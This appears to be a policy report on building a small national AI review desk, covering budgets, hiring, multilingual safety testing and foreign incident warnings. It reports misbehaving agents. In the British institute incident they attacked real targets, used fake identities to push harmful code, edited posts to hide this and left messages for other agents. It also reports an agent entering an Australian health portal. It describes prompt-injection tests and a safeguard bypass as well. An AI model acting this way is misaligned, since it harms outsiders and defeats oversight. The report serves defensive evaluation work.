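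The 15-person unit has four senior specialists, eight engineers and analysts, and three support workers, whose pay totals $381,000 before the extra 20%. It spends $72,000 on 24 local tests, $120,000 on long hacking tests of two models, $26,000 on ten subscriptions, $20,000 on renting 8,000 GPU hours, and $30,000 on 15 laptops. It could inspect suppliers alongside the central bank, write tests in several languages, and examine open-weight models that local firms have modified. The finance ministry should question the hacking tests first, because two a year would miss most new models and the published British results will usually be earlier and better.

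The institute recruits four specialists from abroad at the American salary of $144,000 each. It also employs six local senior specialists, 22 engineers and analysts, and eight support workers, which brings total pay to $1.44 million before the extra 20%. The budget for model access covers 60 local tests ($180,000), long hacking tests of six leading models ($360,000), one such test at Mythos prices ($300,000), and 30 subscriptions ($79,000). Sixteen GPUs running all year cost $350,000, and 40 laptops cost $80,000.

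The institute could build its own practice networks for hacking tests, publish research, and do work for neighbouring countries. But it would have only about a nineteenth of the British institute's yearly budget, and it could not use the money to persuade a developer to share an unreleased model.

The institute is affordable, at about nine cents per resident a year. Finding 40 suitable people to staff it would be much harder, and many would have to leave the banks and the CERT that are supposed to act on its warnings. The illustrative country should therefore start with the desk.

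### Hiring people and keeping them

The American salary is six times what the illustrative country pays an engineer. Dias describes a persistent loss of skilled people from developing countries to richer ones, where pay and career prospects are better. The desk can't outbid foreign employers, so it should plan for people to leave. If staff stay for an average of two years and each replacement takes six months to find, an average of one of the five posts will be empty at any time. At least two people should know how to do each essential job, and the contact lists and test files should never be stored only on one person's laptop.

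Civil-service pay scales may cause trouble sooner. If the CERT's engineers earn $12,000 and the desk offers $24,000, the desk would quickly fill its posts with the CERT's best engineers, which would make the country no safer. A skills allowance for both teams would be fairer, though it would cost more. The central bank could also employ the specialists on its own pay scale and lend them to the desk. Even if the desk's pay doubled, its budget would rise only to $452,000, less than half the cost of the 15-person unit.

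Experience is hard to judge from a job title. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey in which only 37% of people who called themselves algorithmic auditors had ever taken part in an audit. It would be better to give candidates a real system card and an hour to write the advice they would send to a bank. One of the analysts could be a former bank inspector who knows how to get an answer from an evasive supplier. It is easier for an engineer to teach that person to run a test than for the government to find someone who already has both skills.

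Secondments are the fastest way to add staff, and one of the unit's two members is already on loan from the central bank. But if that loan ends in December without a replacement, the unit will lose half its staff. Staff on loan from a commercial bank would know the bank's suppliers well, but they shouldn't review systems that their employer uses or sells. A few months at a foreign institute could also be valuable, as much for the contacts as for the training. The unit should send someone who has a job and a family to come back to, and accept that some people will stay abroad anyway.

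### Money from donors and companies

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think developing countries have too few AI auditors mainly because funding is short, since people acquire the skills once someone pays for the work. They are probably right about auditing deployed systems, although their own organisation would gain from more funding. Even with money, training takes time, and newly trained engineers can emigrate.

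Their record also shows the drawbacks of depending on donors. Because their funding was scattered, they could not always use the same method. They tailored 13 assessments to the needs of a German development programme, which made them lighter than full audits. Two of their three full audits remain unpublished. A grant agreement should therefore give the desk the right to choose its tests and publish the findings.

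Donor money suits one-off work, such as translating a set of tests or fitting out a secure room, but is poorly suited to salaries. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the British institute's Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per research project, about the desk's annual budget. A government that hired five people with a grant of that size would have to find other money for their wages after 12 months or let them go.

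A donor may also be paying for the system under review. If a development bank financed the tax agency's AI agent, the bank's project managers would want the agent running by the promised date. The bank could still pay for the review, but the money should go through the finance ministry, and the project managers should see the findings no earlier than the tax agency does.

Money from AI developers is riskier. A company that gives the desk free access to its models could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding, and the desk might hesitate before publishing the next one. Model access costs the desk $26,000 in total, less than a tenth of its budget, so the government should pay for it. If the government wants the industry to contribute, a compulsory levy on banks is safer than gifts because a bank cannot stop paying when it dislikes a report.

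Staff can also have conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The illustrative country's specialists are more likely to have a relative who resells chatbots than a stake in an AI developer. They should declare such interests in a public register and take no part in cases that involve them.

### What should exist after 6, 12 and 36 months

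The cabinet placed the unit in the CERT on 4 January 2027. It could expand the unit into a five-person desk and release the money in stages, starting with $137,000 for the first six months.

| Date | What should exist | What should stop further spending |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 (6 months) | Four of the five posts filled; an opinion on the tax agency's agent, delivered on time; a list of shared suppliers; a working contact at every large bank and hospital | No bank, hospital or ministry has changed anything on the desk's advice |
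| January 2028 (12 months) | Six local tests, each with a published summary; two people able to do each essential job; at least three changed decisions, each with a named official who made it | Fewer than three changed decisions, or two posts empty for half the year |
| January 2030 (36 months) | All salaries in the state budget; a review by outsiders; a unit of up to 15, if the desk has had to turn away important work | The larger unit changes no more decisions than the desk did, or a donor still pays the salaries |

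NIST plans to measure the American centre's progress by the number of reports it publishes. Reports are easy to count but can go unread. Decisions changed by the desk's advice are a better measure, though the desk might exaggerate its influence. The data protection authority already receives a copy of every opinion, so it could ask the named officials whether the advice changed their decisions.

The desk might also go a year with few warnings to pass on. That would be a poor reason to close it, because it may still be needed later. The CERT can test whether the desk is ready by sending an unannounced practice warning and counting how many banks and hospitals respond within a day. If most do, the cabinet could reasonably keep the desk open for another six months.

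If the desk misses its targets in July, the cabinet should stop hiring and find out why before it releases the other $137,000. If the desk fails in January 2028, the cabinet should close it, give the remaining money to the CERT and keep one person, at about $43,000 a year, to receive foreign warnings. The desk would have cost at most $274,000, compared with almost $4.6 million for running the institute for a year.

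A 40-person institute would make sense only if neighbouring countries shared the cost. Five countries would each pay about $920,000 a year, slightly less than a 15-person unit would cost. Each country would also need its own desk.

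## Reviewing a model with borrowed evidence and a few local tests

The illustrative country's desk can afford six local tests a year, while developers may release ten times as many new models and major updates. The desk therefore has to take most of its evidence from tests done by others. Medicines authorities in small countries have worked this way for decades. Their experience is a useful guide, although it applies less well to AI than a government might hope.

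### How reliance works for medicines

If a company wants to sell a malaria drug in 30 countries, 30 authorities could each review the same trial data. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends that they rely on one another's work wherever possible. They can then spend their own effort on what no foreign authority can do for them, such as watching for side effects, checking products already on sale and overseeing local factories and distributors. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) supports reliance because devices are getting more complex while regulators' resources are increasingly stretched.

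An authority can still refuse a drug that a larger country approved, for example because the drug must stay cold and most local clinics have no refrigerators.

The WHO's collaborative procedure puts this into practice. The WHO or a well-resourced authority first assesses the product. The manufacturer then applies to the national authority and agrees to let the authority's staff read the full assessment in confidence. The staff check that the product is the one that was assessed, look at local matters such as labelling and storage, and aim to decide within 90 days. Afterwards, the manufacturer must tell the authority about changes to the product.

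Evidence on speed is encouraging but thin. A WHO update on diagnostic tests reports that 41 authorities have joined the procedure and that countries registered 38 products through it in an average of 71 days. Without the same authorities' usual times for comparison, we cannot tell how much time reliance saved. The average also covers only products that reached registration, so it does not show whether other applications stalled.

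Reliance can fail at the outset because the manufacturer decides whether to share the assessment (WHO, 2018), and a company with little to earn in a small market may not bother. Reliance can also spread a mistake. American regulators approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999, and its maker withdrew it worldwide in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An authority that relied on the American approval would have repeated the error, though one that reviewed the same early data itself might well have done the same. After the withdrawal, quick notice and prompt removal of the pills from shelves protected patients.

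### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

An AI developer can replace a model, or loosen the filters around it, overnight without changing the product's name, whereas a tablet's formula stays the same until the manufacturer reports a change. The desk should therefore treat any assessment as evidence about one version of the product on one date.

Medicines authorities can also read the full reports, while the desk will usually see only a published summary.

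The biggest difference is that the WHO measures medicines regulators against a common benchmark and lists the ones that others can rely on, while nobody does this for AI institutes. The nearest equivalent is AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI. It covers whether evaluators had enough access and resources, controlled their own analysis and explained their methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight evaluations that involved African evaluators. None documented all the minimum conditions for the African evaluators, and Adan and colleagues suspect that few academic evaluations anywhere would. The desk can still check any report it wants to rely on against the standard, including a British one.

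### Whether safeguards hold in other languages

The systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. But the difference in safety varies greatly between models, and some are less safe in English than in other languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how the international network of institutes measured the gap in early 2025. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Annotators from the participating institutes judged whether each answer was acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers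 and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and no language fell more than about 10–15% below English.

Results for jailbreaking were much weaker than those averages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. In separate prompt injection tests by Japan's institute, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Japanese is hardly a neglected language, so a country should not assume that having many speakers, or rich ones, protects it. Kenyan annotators found Kiswahili answers that refused a request but then gave part of the instructions. In one case, a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

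Both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a single run in each language and that most languages had few annotators. Both models are now far behind the ones a ministry would buy.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. It used another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score how safely each model handled harmful and harmless requests. The table shows some of the scores out of 100.

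| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The best closed model lost almost none of its English score, while the two smallest open-weight models in the table lost more than half of theirs. A ministry that picks a small free model to save money may therefore get the weakest safeguards in its citizens' languages. The top score deserves some caution because OpenAI makes both GPT-5.6 Luna and the model that judged it, and AI judges can give higher scores to models from their own family.

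Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because they could not write a coherent answer in the language. A tester who counts every useless answer as a refusal would mistake this for safety, but the protection could disappear once a new version of the model writes better Hausa.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, provide the strongest evidence against a simple rule linking language to weaker safeguards. They tried 315 harmful prompts in ten languages on 61 model configurations, and 22 of the configurations failed most often in English. For Grok models, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explains little of this difference, since Zhang and colleagues found it in only 2.2% of the Grok answers they checked. The 22 configurations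 represent far fewer than 22 models, because most models appear several times with different settings. Still, the desk cannot predict from the language alone whether a model's safeguards will be weaker in it.

The desk also needs to know whether people or an AI graded the answers, because AI judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others. In the test by Vij and colleagues, the AI judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu answers. It was worse at spotting dangerous answers than those rates suggest. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, people found 111 unacceptable, but the judge had passed 59 of them, so a government that saw only the automated results would have missed more than half.

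The network's next exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which two models attempted in nine languages with simulated tools. Adan and colleagues report that the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but the published records do not show that it ran a model in any of the joint exercises.

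Kenya had a say in what the exercise covered because it contributed tasks, but this does not show that it could repeat the test when a new version of the model appears. The desk should keep its own copies of its tasks and scoring software, and pay for its own model accounts. It doesn't need a data centre to do this. Adan and colleagues describe a European team that ran a study of medical scans from five African countries on a single consumer graphics card.

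### The review step by step

A review can begin with a new model or with a local plan to use one. The steps are the same, but a new model that no local institution has adopted may need only the first four steps and brief advice.

1. Record which published trigger the case met and who will use the answer. A model with much stronger hacking skills needs a review even if nobody in the country buys it.

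2. Collect the system card, published results from foreign institutes, university tests and the developer's reply to the desk's one-page letter. Save dated copies, since companies revise their web pages.

3. For each result, write down who ran the test, on which version, with which safeguards, and who graded the answers. British testers often switch off a developer's filters to find out how dangerous a model could be. Such a result does not show what an ordinary customer would get. A test of the finished product shows that, but might not reveal what the model can do once someone gets around the filters.

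4. List what nobody tested for this country. The list might include its languages, sentences that mix two of them, local documents, and the permissions that a local agent will have.

5. Test the one or two gaps that could change the decision. Native speakers should write or adapt the prompts, because a literal translation can leave a foreign name or law in the middle of a local request.

6. Choose an outcome from the table below and give the reasons in writing.

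7. Name the events that will reopen the case, and set a date for looking at it again even if none of them happens.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, supports the third and fourth steps. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure in another language could come from either. It also notes that an answer that poses little risk in one country may be dangerous in one with few controls on access to biological materials. A foreign institute's finding of "low risk" may therefore depend on laws and inspectors that the importing country lacks.

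| Outcome | When to choose it | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Outside tests cover the local use and show no new danger | A ministry wants a chatbot to summarise public reports |
| Advice | The danger comes from people the state cannot bind | A new model can break into a common type of server, so the CERT tells hospitals to patch it |
| Conditions on use | A rule can contain the weakness | A clerk must approve each change that an agent proposes |
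| Suspension in critical services | Serious harm has begun or is close, and no condition would contain it in time | Lenders disconnect an agent that is approving fraudulent loans |

The desk recommends conditions or a suspension, and the institution with the legal power imposes them after checking that staff can run the service without the model.

The case should be reopened when the supplier changes the model or its filters, when the operator gives an agent a new permission, or after a serious incident at home or abroad. Permission changes are the easiest to miss, because the model stays the same and nobody abroad will announce them. An agent that could only read records in March might be able to amend them in May because a technician changed one setting.

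### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the desk wants to know whether an agent obeys hidden instructions more often in the national language than in English. It believes the agent fails 5% of the time in English, and it wants to notice if the rate is 10% in the national language. The standard formula for comparing two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of prompts needed in each language:

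n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist (the significance level), and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, the average is 0.075 and the top of the formula is about 1.086. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 435 prompts in each language, or 870 in total.

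A much smaller test can mislead. With 40 prompts in each language, the desk would expect two failures in English and four in the other language, but about one time in four the model would appear to do at least as well in the other language as in English. With 100 prompts in each, the desk could reliably distinguish a 5% failure rate only from a rate of about 17.5% or higher. The multilingual joint test used between 100 and 251 prompts for each type of harm, so small differences between two languages on one type of harm may be due to chance.

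The formula assumes that the two sets of prompts are unrelated. If the desk translates the same prompts, it can compare the answers in pairs and may need fewer prompts. Running one prompt eight times only shows how consistent the agent is on that prompt, so it does not replace eight different prompts. This makes the desk's usual test of 200 tasks with eight runs each good for finding erratic behaviour but less useful for comparing languages.

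Some decisions need far fewer prompts. To decide whether an agent may change tax records without supervision, the desk could start with 60 letters. Three successful attacks would be enough to refuse. If none succeeded, that could still be luck, with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. For 435 prompts, that would be about 0.7%.

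### A worked example

The desk receives the tax agency's plan on 1 March 2027 and must answer by 26 March. The details of this case are all invented. A local reseller supplies the agent, which runs on a foreign developer's closed model and would act on taxpayers' letters in English and the national language. Only the desk's first two members are in post, so it has 40 staff days.

The system card reports few successful prompt injections, but the tests were only in English. A foreign institute tested the previous version with its filters off. Nobody tested the model in the national language or as an agent that could change a tax register. The desk decides that it can accept the foreign evidence on hacking skills and should spend its time on the letters.

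One member builds a simulated register of invented taxpayers. Together the members write 435 letters, each with a genuine request, such as a change of address, and a hidden instruction to cancel a debt. A translator produces the national-language versions and a second native speaker checks them. After the agent handles each letter, a short program checks the register to see whether the address has changed and whether the debt is still there. The test doesn't need an AI judge, because the register records a cancelled debt the same way whatever language the letter is in. The program checks the address because an agent that refused every letter would otherwise get a perfect score.

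| Task (invented case) | Staff days | Outside cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the file is complete | 1 | – |
| Read the system card and outside tests | 4 | – |
| Confirm the version and filters with the reseller | 2 | – |
| List what nobody tested | 1 | – |
| Build the register and write the letters | 12 | – |
| Arrange and check the translation | 3 | $2,200 |
| Run 870 attempts and read the failures | 5 | $1,600 |
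| Discuss the findings and write the opinion | 4 | – |
| **Total** | **32** | **$3,800** |

The translation covers about 43,500 words at an invented price of five cents each. The model runs cost $1.84 per attempt, as in the budget. If a senior specialist and an engineer split the work equally, their 32 days cost about $5,200, which brings the review's total to roughly $9,000. The review also leaves them only eight days that month for other work, so the desk could not handle two such cases at once with this staff.

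The agent cancels the debt in 22 of the English letters (5%) and 48 of the national-language letters (11%). A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the English rate is too high for an agent that changes records on its own. A fraudster who sent 20 of these letters would have about a 65% chance of at least one success in English and 90% in the national language, if each letter were an independent attempt.

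The desk therefore recommends conditions on use. The agent may read letters and records and draft changes, but a clerk must approve each change. For letters in the national language, a second clerk must approve any cancelled debt. The tax agency will save less time than it hoped, and its director may fairly complain that clerks also make mistakes. Because the condition would be worthless if tired clerks approved everything, the desk could test them with 50 of the agent's drafts, including a few bad ones.

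On Monday 14 June the reseller notifies the desk that the developer has replaced the model. The desk runs the same 870 letters again, which costs $1,600 and takes three staff days because the letters are already written. The agent now fails on 9 English letters and 40 in the national language. The English improvement is probably real, but chance could explain the smaller change in the national language, so the desk keeps the conditions. The desk never gives the letters to the reseller, which could tune its filters to block those attacks and make the comparison unreliable.

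### When the test itself causes harm

The desk's letters can't do any damage because the register is fake and the agent cannot reach anything else. Hacking tests are much harder to contain. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the British institute lost control of one that July, despite its experienced staff and its own security team.

The institute was comparing two practice networks, on which it ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to find out the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

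The worst incident was an agent's attempt to get harmful code accepted into a piece of open-source software. The agent researched the software's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

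The activity began on 25 July. The institute noticed it on 28 July, when its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The institute had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

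Ordinary error was part of the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute cannot yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real. Because the test conditions were unusual, the results also reveal little about how often a normal product would misbehave in this way.

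AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way. A small body can copy these precautions cheaply for its own tests. The computer that runs the agent should be able to connect only to the model's API, and the tools and data should be fake. A staff member should watch the first runs and be able to stop them. The prompt should tell the agent what it may not do, but the body should not rely on the agent to obey.

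Even with these precautions, a small body should not attempt some tests:

- Hacking tests with internet access, or with the developer's filters switched off. An agent that attacked a company abroad would leave the government to explain itself to that company and its police, and a desk without a security team might learn of the attack from them.
- Any test on a live government system or with real citizens' records, unless the test only reads the records and stays on the agency's own computers.
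- Tests in which several capable agents can reach one another or a shared website, because the British agents used public messages to help one another.
- Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Weapons tests are dangerous even if the model refuses every request, because the questions themselves can contain useful details. The Frontier Model Forum warns that multilingual work adds to this danger, since translators, online translation services and annotation platforms may handle the material. An official who pasted the questions into a free translation website could leak them before the test begins. If a foreign institute needs these tests in the national language, the desk can help it find a trustworthy native speaker with the right scientific training, who would work in the institute's secure rooms and bring none of the material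 home.

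## Obtaining model access and incident warnings from abroad

To do its reviews, the desk needs to be able to open an account on a new model and to hear when a model causes harm. In 2026 an importing country could not rely on either.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members use the model to find and fix flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all American, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic worked with the US government on the risks, and Britain's institute tested the model.

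Even important American institutions could be left out. In April, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury summoned the heads of the country's top banks to warn them about Mythos. The Fed itself then went without the model for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). European banks also had to wait. On 21 April, CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported that they might get access within days or weeks, and that the head of Germany's central bank wanted every institution to have the model.

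India, the clearest case of a developing country that obtained access to Mythos, did so by asking. Its CERT and its agency for critical infrastructure requested the model to look for flaws in systems such as banking and power, according to The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026). In April, before India had an answer, the finance minister told the banks' association to set up a joint mechanism for responding to attacks, which did not require access to Mythos.

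On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* lists 14 of the countries. India is the only developing country listed, though the unlisted countries could include another. Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* puts the number of Indian organisations in single digits, and Anthropic did not name them. Free Press Journal's later *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes CERT-In trying the model on limited data in an isolated environment. Other countries should take the same precautions if they get access.

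The illustrative country would struggle to qualify. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people, twice the country's population. But many members are vendors whose software organisations use around the world, and their patches protect a hospital even if nobody in its country has used Mythos. The desk should therefore find out which foreign vendors its hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, and ask each one whether it belongs to Glasswing and how quickly it sends out fixes.

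Membership would also bring more work than five people can do. The first 50 or so members found over 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. If checking a flaw took half a day, checking 200 would take 100 staff days. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching the flaws. In the meantime, the CERT can scan government software with Claude Security, a product that runs on publicly available models.

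Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, the time for patching runs out between December 2026 and June 2027. American defenders keep getting better tools in the meantime. On 30 November, Anthropic offered them a newer version, Mythos 5.2, through a cloud service for the US government (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

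### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released two further models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were the same model underneath, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only a small group of Glasswing members could use Mythos 5. Three days later the US government forced both offline.

The order, a letter from the Commerce Department, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, which was 3:21 am on Saturday in Dhaka. It required a licence before any foreign national, wherever they were, could use either model, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026). Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly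 90 minutes to comply.

Officials and the company disagree about why this happened. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to its full hacking abilities. A senior official accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously, and said the company had claimed its chief executive was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said the company was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said officials gave no details before asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

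Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute ended, adds that the model had also written code to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight older or weaker models, and all eight could produce the same code. This is good evidence that the trick was no great danger, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government has not published a technical case. It lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the trick in over 99% of cases, a decision that would make sense whether or not the trick was a serious danger.

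The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, although Bove (2026) gives two weeks and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives about three weeks. Ordinary users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so businesses using Claude Opus 4.8 were unaffected. Some Glasswing members also kept the older Mythos Preview, including Cisco and Dragos, according to Outlook Business. It reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had been invited to join but was not yet a member when the order came. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists the agency among the members that lost access. Both reports rely on Bloomberg. In both accounts, the agency, a public body that defends 27 countries, did not have the model after the order, while the two American companies still did.

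American organisations also got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of trusted partners, and Anthropic restored the model to some US organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Foreign members were still waiting on 30 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the loss of access had weakened the cyber defences of American allies.

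The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had for years told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The order also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the technology behind it. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency had reviewed the order, and that the official in charge of export controls said none needed to. These legal doubts offer a minister in Dhaka little protection, because a court would need weeks to undo what the letter did in 90 minutes.

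Politicians abroad reacted by calling for AI systems of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports a proposal in India for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, almost five times the total budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Few developing countries could afford a similar fund, but others in India suggested using open-source and Chinese models, which any country can do. A foreign government can stop updates to an open-weight model, but it cannot switch off a copy that a country already has on its own servers.

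### A warning that took 84 days

On 18 June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

For at least 44 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A reporting deadline can shorten only this second period. With a 72-hour limit like New York's, Australia would have heard by 3 September at the latest. It would have heard in June only if OpenAI had monitored its agents more closely or the portal's own staff had noticed unusual activity.

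Australia did not receive a prompt warning, even though it is a rich country, a close ally of the United States and a member of the international network of institutes. A poorer country should therefore not expect friendly relations to secure one, and should ask for the terms in writing.

| Part of the agreement | Terms for the illustrative country (invented) | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | The developer names an engineer who answers at any hour, and the CERT gives its duty number; both sides test the numbers every three months | A warning that sits in a general mailbox |
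| Deadlines | First notice within 24 hours of suspecting that an agent has entered a computer in the country without permission; a fuller report within 72 hours | Weeks of silence while lawyers settle the wording |
| Preserved logs | The developer keeps its agents' records for a year and deletes nothing after the first notice | An investigation with no evidence |
| Help with repair | The developer lists every account, file and setting the agent touched, and lends an engineer until the owner has closed the hole | A ministry that has to rebuild a whole system because it doesn't know what changed |

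The deadline for reporting an incident should start when the developer first suspects one, because a developer that only has to report after confirming an incident can investigate for a month and still report on time. The terms should also cover incidents during internal testing and training.

The Australian dates show how long logs have to last. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days. If records from 18 June had been kept for that long, they would have been gone by 18 July, before OpenAI knew there was a problem. If the portal's owner had kept logs for 90 days, investigators would have had only six days left to copy them when the news arrived. The illustrative country should therefore require its most important registers to keep login records for a year. The repair includes deleting any data the agent copied, but only after someone has saved the evidence.

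A developer could reasonably worry that every notice will end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, so the government can offer to keep a first notice confidential for 14 days, except from people who need it to protect themselves.

Anthropic has already accepted some similar duties, but only towards the US government. After the June dispute, it promised to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them. The illustrative country can ask Anthropic to make the same promise to the country's CERT, since sending a finished report to one more recipient takes almost no extra work.

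Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If companies adopt the scale, an agreement could require them to give immediate notice of any jailbreak above a certain score. The plain rule about unauthorised entry is still needed because the scale would not cover the Australian case, in which no attacker needed to trick the model.

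Many developers will see little reason to sign. The government could add the terms to public contracts, make the request jointly with neighbouring countries, or publish a list of the companies that have agreed. The emergency number is worth having even if a developer refuses everything else.

### What each route delivers and what it asks

Developing countries have gained the most so far from direct contact with developers. Even ordinary access can depend on it. Until late September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo needed a workaround such as a VPN to use Claude. The country's digital ministry credited the change to its official outreach to Anthropic, according to *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026). Neither side has explained what the ministry asked for or offered. Legislators should ask, because a government that had, for example, promised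 to buy the product in return for access might be reluctant to criticise it.

| Route | What it has delivered to developing countries | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Mythos for a few Indian organisations; ordinary access for the Congo | Security checks; other terms are mostly private |
| Agreements with stronger institutes | Published results and free software, which need no agreement | For anything secret, safe handling and probably some distance from the partner's rivals |
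| International network of institutes | A part for Kenya in joint tests; guidance that anyone can use | Staff time and common methods |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Free assessments, and a seat for every state | No alignment with a bloc |
| Pax Silica | Membership for India, but no warnings or model access that can be traced to it | Cooperation with the US on supply chains, and less dependence on China |
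| World AI Cooperation Organization | An offer of training and shared technology | Support for a Chinese-led institution |

An agreement with Britain's institute would help the illustrative country get findings early, but the White House's request in September showed that Britain's own access to models can stop. The country should ask for something modest, such as a phone call when the institute finds that a new model can break into a common type of server.

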